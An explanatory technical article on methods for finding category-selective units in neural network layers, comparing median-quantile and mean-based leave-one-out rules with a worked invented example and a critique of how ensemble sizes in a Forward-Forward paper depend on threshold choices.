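# Identifying category-selective units in a neural network layer: mean-activation and density-based methods and their sensitivity to thresholds

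## What a category-selective unit is and what data is needed to find one

A category-selective unit is a single computing element of a neural network that responds more strongly to one category of input, such as images of faces, than to others. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) describe the classic finding that some cells and patches of cortex respond more, on average, to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and only weakly to anything else. Researchers look for units with the same property in artificial networks, partly to compare networks with brains and partly to find units with a known role that they can inspect or switch off.

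Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) described an early and much-discussed search in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then tested how well each neuron alone could tell faces from other pictures. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the test images correctly.

A more recent and much smaller case shows how much the set of units assigned to a category can depend on the method as well as the network. In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained with an unusual learning algorithm develop very small groups of active units, each specific to a category. Between the first version, posted in May 2023, and the fourth, posted in March 2025 for publication in *Transactions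 on Machine Learning Research*, they changed the rule that decides which units belong to a group.

### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, and a layer is a set of units that usually take their input from the layer below. Each unit does a small sum. It multiplies every incoming number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

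*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,  *a* = *f*(*z*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation, one number for each input. (Many authors write "neuron" for "unit". The two words mean the same thing here, as long as nobody takes the biological one too seriously.)

The choice of *f* affects what "inactive" can mean. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), leaves positive totals unchanged, with no upper limit, and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU unit can be inactive in the sense of outputting exactly zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), maps every total to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 even when its inputs cancel out, so researchers must choose a cutoff before calling it inactive.

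### The category matrix

To look for units that respond to sandals, a researcher feeds pictures of sandals one at a time to a trained network with fixed weights and records the activation of every unit in the layer. The resulting table, called the *category matrix* for sandals, has one row per image and one column per unit. Ten categories give ten matrices with the same columns. It makes sense to keep the full matrices because any summary of a unit's behaviour discards information that a later check may need, and a matrix of a thousand images by two thousand units takes only 8 megabytes at four bytes per number.

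Here is an invented layer of 20 units, small enough to work through by hand. The category is sandals, represented by five pictures. Sixteen of the units respond identically, so they share a column.

| Sandal image | A | B | C | D | Each of 16 background units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.05 |
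| 5 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |

Unit A responds strongly and steadily, so any sensible method should select it. Units B, C and D are included as harder cases. B gives the highest value in the table for two sandals and zero for the other three. C responds to every sandal, but at about a third of A's level. D has a single spike, which could be a response to something odd in that one photograph. The background units stay at 0.05 for every picture.

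Tosato and colleagues draw the category matrix as an *activation map*, a picture in which images run down the page, units run across it, and colour stands for activation. A unit that is active for nearly every image of the category makes an unbroken column of colour, so an ensemble appears as a few vertical stripes on a plain ground. In a map of the invented layer, A would be a full stripe, B the top two-fifths of one, and D a dot. (A *horizontal* stripe would mean one image that drives a lot of units at once, which is a reason to go and look at the image.)

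Whether C is visible depends on the colour scale, and normalising the map can easily spoil it. For a figure covering 400 images from five domains, Prince and colleagues converted each unit's responses to *z*-scores by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This shows which domain each unit favours. Within a single category matrix, the same step would erase the difference between a strong unit and a weak one. A's values deviate from their mean by 0.06, 0.03, 0, −0.03 and −0.06, and C's by 0.04, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.04. These patterns are proportional, so A and C would have identical *z*-scores. The background units would have none, since their standard deviation is zero.

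### Where the word "ensemble" comes from

The term descends from *cell assembly*, which the psychologist Donald Hebb introduced in his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*. He had been working towards the idea since at least his 1932 master's thesis, according to *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó on Donald O. Hebb's neuropsychological theory*. His most important step was to borrow the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó's closed loops of neurons, which can keep a signal going after the stimulus has stopped. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* describes Hebb's cell assembly as a group of neurons in closed pathways that perceptual learning has joined together. Hebb treated its ability to fire without a stimulus as the basis of thought.

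Modern definitions are less strict. The review *Neuronal ensembles* (Yuste, Cossart and Yaksi, 2024), which the final version of the Forward-Forward paper cites, defines ensembles as "groups of neurons displaying recurring patterns of coordinated activity". Some researchers treat "assembly" and "ensemble" as near synonyms, but others distinguish them. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns*, for example, reserves "cell assembly" for Hebb's fixed and strongly interconnected group, in which a few active members can activate all the rest, and uses "ensemble" for neurons that merely fire together within short time bins.

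Hansel and Yuste (2024) report in *Neural ensembles* that an ensemble in the visual cortex of mice contains about 10% of the imaged neurons, and that one neuron can take part in several ensembles. Biological ensembles can therefore be small and can overlap, which is useful to know when comparing them with artificial layers.

A biological ensemble is a set of cells that repeatedly fire at the same moment. The analogy to a simple feedforward network is weak here, because the network has one activation per unit per image and no loops through which one unit could set off another. The rows of the category matrix therefore replace time bins, and "coordinated" means "active for the same images". *Approaches and considerations of studying neuronal ensembles* (Davidson, Mascarin and colleagues, 2023) describes ensembles as sparsely distributed groups of neurons that become active in response to a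 specific stimulus, which fits the artificial case better than Hebb's description does. In a network layer, an ensemble is then the set of units that a given method counts as responding to a category, so it depends on the method as well as the network.

Hansel and Yuste count neurons that specifically fall *silent* as part of an ensemble (the "offsemble"), along with those that become active (the "onsemble"), but silent units are usually left out when the idea is applied to artificial networks. A unit that is active for every kind of shoe except sandals carries information about sandals, yet a search for units with high activation on sandals will miss it.

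### The three networks of the main case

Tosato and colleagues compare three networks of ReLU units that were trained differently. BP was trained by ordinary backpropagation, which runs an image forward through the layers, measures the error at the output, and sends corrections back through every layer. The error here is the usual classification loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct category. FF was trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Instead of a forward and a backward pass, it makes two forward passes, one on "positive" data and one on "negative" data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make a quantity called *goodness* high for the positive data and low for the negative data. Goodness is typically the sum of the squared activations in the layer, as *Stochastic Forward-Forward Learning through Representational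 Dimensionality Compression* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains. In Hinton's supervised version, a positive example is an image with its correct label written into a few of the pixels, and a negative example is the same image with a wrong label. The third network, BP/FF, uses the goodness objective but was trained by backpropagation, so it helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the algorithm. Sparse ensembles appeared in FF and could also appear in BP/FF, but BP did not typically develop them, which suggests that they come from the objective rather than the algorithm. Tosato and colleagues first used MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes, bags and shoes), and later SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each dataset has ten categories.

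The objective also affects what the size of an activation means. In a plain network like BP, multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's output. So when one unit in BP gives 0.9 and its neighbour gives 0.3, the ratio may reflect only the scale of the weights that training happened to produce. Size is meaningful in FF because goodness is a sum of squared activations, and training makes that sum large or small. Squaring also favours concentration, since ten units at 1 give a goodness of 10 while one unit at 10 gives 100. This may partly explain why so few units end up active. The difference in what size means matters when the same cutoff is applied to FF and BP.

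### Comparing units and comparing categories

When people say that a unit is "selective for sandals", they mean either that it is among the most active units in the layer when the picture shows a sandal, or that sandals activate it more than any other category does. A unit often meets one of these definitions but not the other.

Summarizing each column of every category matrix with a single number, such as its mean, gives a table with one row per category and one column per unit. The sandal row shows which units are most active for sandals, and a unit's column shows which category it prefers. A method that uses only the sandal matrix provides only the sandal row, so it cannot determine whether a unit prefers sandals, whatever threshold it uses.

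The table above contains only sandals, so it cannot show whether a unit is selective for them. In the invented layer, A has the highest mean for sandals, 0.90. If its mean is also 0.90 for coats, bags and every other category in FashionMNIST, it is always on and does not distinguish between categories. C has a mean of only 0.30 for sandals, but if it gives zero for every other category, it is a very good sandal detector. Tosato and colleagues show real examples of the first problem, units in the third layer that are active without telling the categories apart.

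"Category-selective" properly describes how a unit's responses to different categories compare, and Prince and colleagues use the term this way. High activity for one category makes a unit a candidate, but we also need its responses to other categories to determine whether it is selective.

Le and colleagues' old experiment is a clean instance of comparing categories. Their test set held 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest random objects. For each neuron they took the lowest and highest activation, placed 20 evenly spaced cutoffs in between, and kept the cutoff that best separated faces from the rest. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the best neuron's 81.7% is a real but not overwhelming gain. When they removed the images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron dropped to 72.5%, about what they could get from simple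 linear filters. No neuron's score depends on how loud its neighbours are. It does not depend on the neuron's own scale either: multiply all its activations by ten, and the cutoffs move with them. The rescaling problem that dogs comparisons between units disappears here. (The 81.7% is somewhat flattering for another reason. Le and colleagues used the same images to pick the neuron, to pick its cutoff and to report its accuracy.)

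A comparison between categories can show that a set of units is selective on average without showing that each unit is. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a contrast of faces with objects to pick out 339 units, and reports that these respond more to faces than to all the other categories (paired *t*(338) = 27.4). The 338 degrees of freedom are the number of units minus one, so the test treats units as the observations and establishes only that their mean response favours faces. A few of the units could prefer bodies and barely change the result. The test is therefore adequate for a claim about a region of the network but too weak to support a claim about any single unit.

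### Choices that come before any threshold

Researchers make several decisions before they apply the threshold above which a unit is selected, and these can change the result as much as the threshold does, though the threshold gets more attention. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which looks for the parts of an image generator that respond to a given concept, sensibly separates these steps. It first defines what counts as a unit, then the statistic that measures the unit's activity, and then the selection rule. The choice of images belongs before all three.

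Training images are the worst source, since a unit may respond to particular pictures that the network has fitted closely. Tosato and colleagues record responses to test images, which the network did not learn from. Prince and colleagues use a separate *localizer* set, made for finding selective regions in human brains: 288 greyscale pictures for each of five categories, plus 144 scrambled ones. This set allows direct comparison with brain data, but its range is narrow. Its "objects" are cars and guitars, so a "face-selective" unit found with it has only been shown to prefer faces to cars, guitars and a few other things. Prince and colleagues therefore checked the units on a second set, in colour and with more varied objects, and found the same preferences.

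Tosato and colleagues keep only the images that the network classifies correctly. This is reasonable because when the network misclassifies a sandal as a sneaker, the units that respond are probably sneaker units, which would add sneaker responses to the sandal matrix. But the network's answer depends on the units under study, so the filter tends to remove images for which a useful unit was inactive. Suppose the invented network misclassified images 3, 4 and 5 *because* B did not respond. Without those three images, B's mean rises from 0.40 to 1 and its median from 0 to 1. B then ranks above A, whose mean over the two remaining images is 0.945, even though B failed to respond to three of the five sandals.

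The filter also bites unevenly. A network that classifies nearly every MNIST digit correctly loses almost no rows, and one that gets half of CIFAR-10 right loses half of them, so a contrast between the two datasets is partly a contrast between filters. It is cheap to build the matrix both ways and see whether the ensemble changes. (For some networks the issue never comes up. The main model of Prince and colleagues and the one of Le and colleagues learned without labels and have no category outputs, so there is no such thing as a correct classification to filter on.)

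In Forward-Forward networks where the label is part of the input, as in Hinton's supervised version, one way to classify an image is to run it once with each candidate label and choose the label that gives the highest goodness. With ten classes, an image of a sandal then yields ten possible rows for the activation matrix. If only the row with the correct label is kept for each image, every row in the sandal matrix shares the same few label pixels, and a unit could be consistently active across those rows by responding to the label pixels and ignoring the sandal. Running the same images with a neutral label would help distinguish a response to the label from a response to the image.

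What counts as a unit is clear in a fully connected layer but ambiguous in a convolutional layer, the standard type for images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter (a kernel) across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The outputs of one kernel form a channel. A layer with 64 channels of 14 by 14 positions has 12,544 units if each position in each channel counts separately, and 64 if each channel counts as one. Prince and colleagues treat every position as its own unit, with no pooling. Le and colleagues do too, which was nearly unavoidable because their network did not share weights between positions. In brain imaging, the unit is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, because that is what the scanner measures.

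Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, counted face-selective units in one network using both single positions and whole kernels as the units. The network had learned to recognise both faces and objects. They chose it because it has a distinct set of face-specific kernels, and switching those off selectively harms its performance on faces. They measured selectivity with *d*′, an index of how far apart the responses to faces and non-faces lie. At most 3% of single positions in any of the five layers counted as face-selective, compared with up to 35% of whole kernels for the same pictures. This is probably because a single position responds only when the right part of a face lands on it, while the kernel as a whole responds to the face wherever it is.

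The pooling method also affects how many selective kernels are found. Lado and Dobs consistently found fewer when they averaged a channel over positions than when they took the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). This can happen because averaging dilutes a strong response confined to a few positions. For example, if a small face drives ten of a channel's 196 positions to 5 and leaves the rest at zero, the average is 0.255. A texture that drives all 196 positions to 0.255 has the same average, so the average does not distinguish the two. The maximum is 5 for the face and 0.255 for the texture, and the L2 norm is 15.8 for the face and 3.6 for the texture. Both the average and the maximum are valid choices, but the average measures how much of the picture contains the feature, while the maximum measures whether the feature is there at all.

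A smaller decision is whether to measure a unit's activation before or after the ReLU. Prince and colleagues search each stage separately. Before the ReLU, activations can be negative, so they distinguish a unit that narrowly failed to respond from one that was far from responding. But a ratio such as "twice as high as for other categories" makes no sense when the other response is −0.4, so Prince and colleagues apply their two-to-one criterion only after the ReLU.

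The last step is to reduce each column of the category matrix to one number, such as its mean or median. The mean uses every value, so a few large ones can raise it considerably. Two images are enough to give B a mean of 0.40, higher than that of the reliable C. The median, the middle value once the column is sorted, ignores how high the peaks go. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for more than half of the images, its median is exactly zero, however strongly it responds to the others. In the invented layer, B and D therefore tie for the lowest median at zero, below the background units at 0.05, even though B has the second-highest mean of the 20 units.

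The third candidate is the share of images that activate the unit. This measure is the closest match to the unbroken stripe a viewer notices in an activation map, but it ignores how strongly the unit activates. It also requires a threshold for what counts as activating. If any value above zero counts, the natural choice for ReLU, A and C score 100%, B 40% and D 20%, but all sixteen background units also score 100%, because their activation of 0.05 is above zero. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduces the background units to 0% and leaves the other four unchanged. Raising it to 0.5 reduces C to 0% as well.

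## Selecting units by median activation and a quantile threshold

The May 2023 version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* used the median to summarise each unit and a cutoff that moves with the activations themselves. Its networks had 784 sigmoid units in every layer, where the published ones have ReLU units, and the sigmoid may explain one odd entry in the results. The rule, Method 1 in what follows, works on one layer and one category at a time:

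1. Pool all the values in the category matrix, ignoring which unit and which image each one came from.
2. Take a quantile *q* of the pool as the cutoff *T*. At *q* = 0.95, 95% of the values lie at or below *T*.
3. Compute each unit's median over the images, and keep the unit if its median is more than *T*.

Tosato and colleagues chose the median because a few outlying images hardly affect it. For an odd number of images, a unit's median exceeds *T* exactly when more than half of its values do. A unit therefore belongs to the sandal ensemble if its activation exceeds *T* for most sandal images, no matter how far.

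The quantile has an advantage over a fixed number such as 0.5, which may suit FF and be useless in BP. If all the activations in a layer become ten times larger, *T* does too, and the ensemble stays the same. (This doesn't help when a single unit is rescaled and its neighbours are not.)

### The invented layer

The 20 units' activations for five sandals give 100 values, so we can find any quantile by counting up from the smallest. The first seven values are zeros, three from B and four from D, and the next eighty are the background units' activations, all 0.05. C's five values are 88th to 92nd, D's spike of 0.80 is 93rd, A's five values are 94th to 98th, and B's two values of 1 are 99th and 100th. The 0.95 quantile is the 95th value, 0.87.

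| Quantile | Cutoff *T* | Median more than *T* | Median at least *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.93 | none | none |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | A | A |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | A, C | A, C and all 16 background units |

At a quantile of 0.97, the method misses even A. Only three values in the matrix are above 0.93, and A would need all three for a majority of its five values to be that high. Two of them belong to B, so B helps keep A from being selected. B itself can't be selected at any quantile if the median must be more than the cutoff. Its median is zero, which is the lowest value in the matrix, and no cutoff can be lower than that.

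At 0.85 the cutoff falls to 0.05, within the block of background values, and C passes easily. The background units have a median of exactly 0.05, so changing `>` to `>=` in the code admits them and increases the ensemble from two units to eighteen.

This follows from the definition of a quantile. According to the documentation of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, a number *x* is the quantile *q* if the share of values below *x* is at most *q* and the share at or below *x* is at least *q*. The second condition limits the share strictly above the cutoff to 1 − *q*, but neither condition sets an upper limit on the share at or above it. In the invented layer, 13 values are above 0.05 and 93 are at or above it, and both counts are consistent with 0.05 being the 0.85 quantile.

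By default, NumPy interpolates between neighbouring values, which makes the 0.95 quantile 0.8715 instead of 0.87 but doesn't change the result here. At 0.96, the choice of method matters, because the 96th value is 0.90, exactly A's median, while the interpolated quantile is 0.9012. If the median must be at least the threshold, A qualifies with 0.90 but not with 0.9012. The option `inverted_cdf` always returns a value that occurs in the data, which makes ties easier to spot.

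The other complication is the `axis` argument. By default, the function flattens the matrix and pools all the values, as Method 1 requires. If images are in rows, setting `axis=0` returns a separate quantile for each unit instead. A unit's median can't exceed its own 0.95 quantile, so this mistake leaves every ensemble empty, which people will notice.

### What the quiet units do to the cutoff

Because the cutoff comes from the whole pool, units that never respond to anything still affect which units are selected. Suppose the invented layer had 48 background units instead of 16. The matrix would then hold 260 values, and the 0.95 quantile would be the 247th, which is 0.05. C would join A in the ensemble, even though its responses to the sandals would be the same. With four background units, the matrix would hold 40 values, the cutoff would be 0.96, and the ensemble would be empty.

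The same quantile is therefore stricter in a layer with few idle units than in one with many. This complicates comparisons between FF and BP, because the number of idle units is one of the things researchers want to compare.

Other work avoids the problem by giving each unit its own cutoff. *Network Dissection* (2017), a method for matching units in image networks to labelled concepts, takes unit *k*'s activations at every position of every image in a large annotated dataset and sets the cutoff *T*ₖ so that only 0.5% of them exceed it. Other units don't affect *T*ₖ, and if unit *k*'s activations become ten times larger, so does *T*ₖ.

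By construction, every unit exceeds such a cutoff at about the same share of positions, however weak or erratic it is, so the cutoff can't be used to select units. It only marks where in the pictures each unit is most active. *Network Dissection* then scales this map up to the size of the picture and compares it with a hand-labelled outline of the concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and a unit counts as a detector if its score is high enough. If a unit passes for several concepts, the analysis keeps the best match. A unit that responds to a concept missing from the labelled dataset will score badly, however clean its response is.

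*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also evaluates each unit relative to its own activations. It takes a unit's activations over a set of probe images, divides their 99th percentile by their median, and treats the unit as having a well-defined function if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A high median over all kinds of images counts against a unit because the unit is then active most of the time, whereas in Method 1 a high median over sandal images puts a unit in the sandal ensemble.

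Take A again, and suppose the probe images include ten categories in equal numbers. If A gives 0.05 for everything except sandals, its ratio is about 19. If it responds to every category as it does to sandals, the ratio is barely above 1. Method 1 selects A in both cases. (The ratio has a weakness of its own: if a ReLU unit's median is zero, there is nothing to divide by.)

### How large an ensemble can get

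Method 1 has a built-in maximum, which follows from the definition in a few lines. Let the layer have *n* units and the category *m* images, so that the matrix has *mn* values. At most (1 − *q*)*mn* of these lie strictly above *T*. (Interpolation can let through one more, which is negligible in a real matrix.) A selected unit has a median above *T*, so at least half of its *m* values are above *T*. If the method selects *k* units, they need at least *km*/2 such values between them, and therefore

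*km*/2 ≤ (1 − *q*)*mn*,  so  *k* ≤ 2(1 − *q*)*n*

The number of images cancels out, so adding more sandal images does not raise the limit. For 784 units and a quantile of 0.95, the limit is 78 units, about a tenth of the layer. Even if 200 units responded to every sandal, Method 1 could select at most 78 of them at this quantile.

An ensemble approaches the limit only if its units exceed the cutoff on barely more than half of the images. Suppose instead that each unit gives the same value for every image in the category, and that this value differs between units. Each unit's median is then its fixed value, so only the units in the top 5% pass. This selects (1 − *q*)*n* units, or about 39 out of 784, regardless of what the network has learned and even if its weights are random.

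A very active layer can also have no ensemble. If all 20 units of the invented layer had the same five responses as A, the pool would hold twenty copies each of 0.84, 0.87, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96, and its 0.95 quantile would be 0.96. Every unit would have a median of 0.90, so none would pass, even though they all respond strongly to every sandal. This is because a pooled quantile selects only units that stand out from the rest of the layer.

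A small ensemble can mean that few units are active, but a layer in which hundreds of units respond about equally, each with some variation from image to image, also produces a small or empty ensemble. Ensemble size alone can't distinguish these cases, but either the activation map or the value of *T* can, and reporting *T* takes no extra work.

### The ensemble sizes in the 2023 preprint

The preprint's table of ensemble sizes uses the quantile 0.95, so the two reference numbers are 39 and 78. Several of the third layers in the table have ensembles of about 39 units. The simplest explanation is that the units in those layers differed much more from one another than any one unit did from image to image, which is close to the case of fixed responses. If so, the ensembles have about 39 units because that is 5% of 784, the share set by the researchers' choice of quantile.

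Those layers may still have learned something. A unit can be steady across sandals and respond quite differently to coats, so the 39 units for one category need not be the 39 for another. But the number 39 isn't evidence of how many units a category uses, because if Tosato and colleagues had chosen 0.90, the same layers would presumably have had ensembles of about 78.

The 288-unit ensemble in the first layer of BP is harder to explain. For 288 medians to be above the cutoff, at least 18% of the values in the matrix would have to be above it, but at most 5% can be above a 0.95 quantile. Either the rule used for this entry differs from the one described, or the entry is wrong.

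Ties are the most likely cause. In single-precision arithmetic, a sigmoid unit outputs exactly 1 once its weighted total passes about 17, because the computer rounds off the remaining difference. If more than 5% of the values in a matrix are exactly 1, the 0.95 quantile is also 1. No median can be more than 1, so the rule as described selects no units. If the rule said "at least" instead of "more than", it would select every unit that saturates on most of the images, and the limit of 78 would no longer apply. This is the same jump as the one from two units to eighteen in the invented layer.

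The accuracy figures weakly support this explanation. The preprint lists an accuracy of 0.77 for BP, with a large spread between runs, so some runs probably trained badly. Saturation is a common cause of bad training in sigmoid networks because the slope of the sigmoid, *a*(1 − *a*), is near zero when *a* is near 1, so backpropagation can hardly correct a saturated unit.

The cutoff could also have been computed from some other pool, but the obvious candidates don't explain the ensemble sizes well. Pooling three layers of 784 units raises the limit for any one layer to 235, which is still below 288. Pooling all ten categories would let a single category exceed 78, but the average over equally large categories would still be at most 78. If 0.95 were a fixed activation level instead of a quantile, an ensemble could be any size, but the repeated 39s would be a strange coincidence.

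The code would settle the question quickly, but the preprint doesn't link to it. Anyone repeating the experiment can test the explanation by applying Method 1 to the weighted totals *z* instead of the activations. The sigmoid preserves order, so the same units should pass, apart from ties and small effects of averaging and interpolation. Totals of 20 and 30, for example, are tied at 1 after the sigmoid but differ before it. If the 288 units come from saturation, the ensemble should shrink to 78 or fewer.

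The same problem occurs with ReLU units at the other end of the scale, where exact zeros are common. Suppose ten of 784 units respond to sandals and the others output zero. Only 1.3% of the values are positive, so the 0.95 quantile is zero. A unit with a median of just 0.001 then passes if the rule is "more than" the cutoff, and the whole layer passes if the rule is "at least" the cutoff. Counting how many values in the matrix equal the cutoff is a useful check before trusting an ensemble.

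For FF on MNIST, the preprint gives average ensemble sizes of 2.7, 5.5 and 1.5 units in the three layers, each below 1% of its layer. These averages are far below both 39 and 78, so the built-in maximum did not produce them. Tosato and colleagues dropped the median rule in the published paper.

Without ties, 5% of the activation values lie above the cutoff, which is as many as 39 units would produce if they exceeded it on every image. The 2.7 units selected in the first layer can account for at most 7% of those values. At least 93% must therefore come from units that exceed the cutoff on half of the images or fewer. These responses may be tiny, because a sigmoid unit almost never outputs exactly zero and a quantile depends only on rank. A cutoff of around 0.01 would mean that the layer was almost silent apart from a few units, while a cutoff of 0.9 would mean that many other units responded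 strongly to some of the digits.

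## Selecting units by mean activation

The simplest way to use the mean is to rank the units by it and keep the top few. In the invented layer, A ranks first with 0.90, followed by B (0.40), C (0.30), D (0.16) and the sixteen background units (0.05 each). Keeping three units gives A, B and C, and keeping 5% of the layer gives A alone. Keeping five requires an arbitrary choice, because sixteen units tie for fifth place and the code will break the tie by column order.

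The ranking stays the same if every activation in the layer becomes ten times larger, and idle units, which shifted the cutoff of Method 1 so much, don't change the order at the top. Ranking also gives sets of equal size, which helps a researcher compare the effects of switching off the same number of units in two networks. But the size of the set can't count as a finding, because the researcher chose it in advance. Ranking selects the top 5% of units even if no unit in the layer responds to sandals.

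### The leave-one-out rule

Ensemble size is one of the main results of Tosato and colleagues, so they need a rule that leaves it open. The later versions of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* compare each unit with the rest of its layer, one category at a time:

1. Compute each unit's mean activation over the images of the category.
2. For each unit, average the means of all the *other* units in the layer. This is its leave-one-out mean.
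3. Keep the unit if its own mean is more than *k* times its leave-one-out mean.

In the invented layer, the means of the 19 units other than A add up to 1.66, so A's leave-one-out mean is 0.087. A's own mean is about ten times that. For a background unit, the means of the other 19 units add up to 2.51 and average 0.132, well above the unit's own mean of 0.05.

A and the background unit seem to face different standards here, 0.087 and 0.132, but a little algebra shows that they don't. Let *μ* be the mean of the unit being judged, *n* the number of units, and *S* the sum of all *n* unit means. The other units then add up to *S* − *μ*, and the rule is

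*μ* > *k*(*S* − *μ*)/(*n* − 1)

Multiplying by *n* − 1 and moving the *μ* terms to the left gives

*μ*(*n* − 1 + *k*) > *kS*,  so  *μ* > *kS*/(*n* − 1 + *k*)

*S* is the same for every unit, so the whole layer shares one cutoff. With *k* = 1, the cutoff is *S*/*n*, the layer mean, so leaving the unit out of the average makes no difference to which units pass. With *k* = 2, it makes almost no difference, since the cutoff in a layer of 784 units is 1.9975 times the layer mean instead of 2 times.

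For the invented layer, *n* = 20 and *S* = 2.56.

| Factor *k* | Cutoff | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | 0.244 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.349 | A, B |

Unit D passes at factor 1 because of one photograph. Factor 1 is generally a very weak requirement. Unless all units have the same mean, at least one exceeds the layer mean, and about half do if the means are distributed symmetrically. Factor 2 is stricter, but how much stricter depends on the shape of the distribution. If the unit means follow an exponential distribution (many small values and progressively fewer large ones), 37% of the units exceed the layer mean and 14% exceed twice the layer mean.

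Because the rule uses the mean, at factor 3 it drops C, which responds to every sandal, and keeps B, which does not respond to most of them. Method 1 instead favors C and never selects B.

One extreme response can also remove other units from the ensemble. Suppose D's spike were 4 instead of 0.80, which is possible for a ReLU unit. D's mean would rise to 0.80, *S* to 3.20, and the factor-2 cutoff to 0.305. D would join the ensemble and C would leave it, although C's responses hadn't changed. Anyone using a mean rule should first check the largest few values in the matrix.

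Adding idle units again lowers the cutoff. With 48 idle units instead of 16, the factor-2 cutoff falls to 0.157 and D is also selected. With only four, it rises to 0.436 and only A is selected.

Like Method 1, the rule limits the size of the ensemble, but its limit is much higher. ReLU activations are never negative, so the means of the selected units can't add up to more than *S*. Each of them is above *kS*/(*n* − 1 + *k*), so there must be fewer than (*n* − 1 + *k*)/*k* of them. At factor 2 that is about half the layer. One more active unit can empty an ensemble that is at this limit. If ten of 20 units have a mean of 1 and the rest have a mean of zero, the cutoff is 0.952 and all ten are selected. If an eleventh unit also has a mean of 1, the cutoff rises to 1.048 and no units are selected.

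Below the limit, the size of the selected set can vary with the activations. This is an improvement on the quantile rule, which pushed steady units towards a fixed 5% of the layer.

### The change of factor between 2024 and 2025

The third version of Tosato and colleagues' paper, posted in June 2024, describes the rule with a factor of 1, but the text published in 2025 gives the factor as 2. The tables of ensemble sizes are identical in both versions.

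Both descriptions are very unlikely to fit the same tables. Every unit that passes at factor 2 also passes at factor 1, so moving to factor 2 can only remove units. The average sizes stay the same only if hardly any unit, in any layer of any network that the tables cover, has a mean between one and two times the layer mean. In the exponential case above, 23% of the units fall in that range, and the invented layer also has one there, D.

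Judging from the two texts, the tables probably come from a single calculation and only the sentence describing it changed, but we can't tell which factor the calculation used. The more natural guess is that the code always used 2 and Tosato and colleagues corrected the description before publication. They could also have changed the rule in the text and left the old numbers in place. The ensemble sizes in the tables are consistent with either factor, since even the largest is far below both limits. Retraining one of the networks and applying both factors should settle the question, because the two ensembles ought to differ a lot. Until then, anyone who follows the 2024 description and gets larger ensembles than those in the tables may still have trained the network correctly.

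### The published ensemble sizes

For FF on MNIST, the published ensembles contain on average 3.69%, 5.31% and 1.36% of the units in the first, second and third layers. On CIFAR-10 they reach about 21% of a layer.

The first preprint's averages for the same three layers are about 0.34%, 0.70% and 0.19%, so the published ensembles are seven to eleven times larger as shares of the layer. This difference cannot be attributed entirely to the selection rule, because the networks also changed from sigmoid to ReLU units. In both versions, the second layer has the largest ensembles and the third has the smallest.

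The abstract became more cautious over the same period. In the second version, from October 2023, Tosato and colleagues still described the ensembles as consisting of an "extremely low number of active units" and suggested that Forward-Forward might be a better model of learning in the cortex than backpropagation. By March 2025, they had dropped both "extremely" and this suggestion from the published abstract, though they still likened the ensembles to those in sensory areas of the cortex. The new wording fits the new numbers better, since a fifth of a layer is hard to call extremely low.

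The MNIST figures are below the roughly 10% that Hansel and Yuste give for the mouse visual cortex, and the largest CIFAR-10 figures are about double that. An imaging study and a mean-activation rule define membership so differently that rough agreement between their percentages is weak evidence of any similarity between the networks and the cortex.

### The sparsity condition

An ensemble can be small even when every unit in the layer is active. Suppose 19 of 20 units have a mean activation of 0.5 for sandals and one has a mean of 1.1. The factor-2 cutoff is 1.01, so the ensemble contains only one unit, 5% of the layer.

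Tosato and colleagues guard against this with a second condition. They measure how sparse a layer's activity is, and where the sparsity is below 0.5 they don't define ensembles. Their measure is the Hoyer index. For *n* activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂)/(√*n* − 1)

where *L*₁ is the sum of the absolute values and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. If only one unit is active, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are equal and *H* is 1. If all units are equally active, *L*₁/*L*₂ is √*n* and *H* is 0. Multiplying every activation by the same number changes nothing. The layer of 19 moderate units and one stronger one has a sparsity of 0.04, so the condition would exclude it at once.

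The unit means of the invented layer have *L*₁ = 2.56 and *L*₂ = 1.061. Their ratio is 2.413, which gives *H* = 0.59, so the layer qualifies. Computing *H* separately for each of the five sandals and averaging the results gives 0.67. The difference comes from B and D, which are inactive for most sandals but have a mean above zero.

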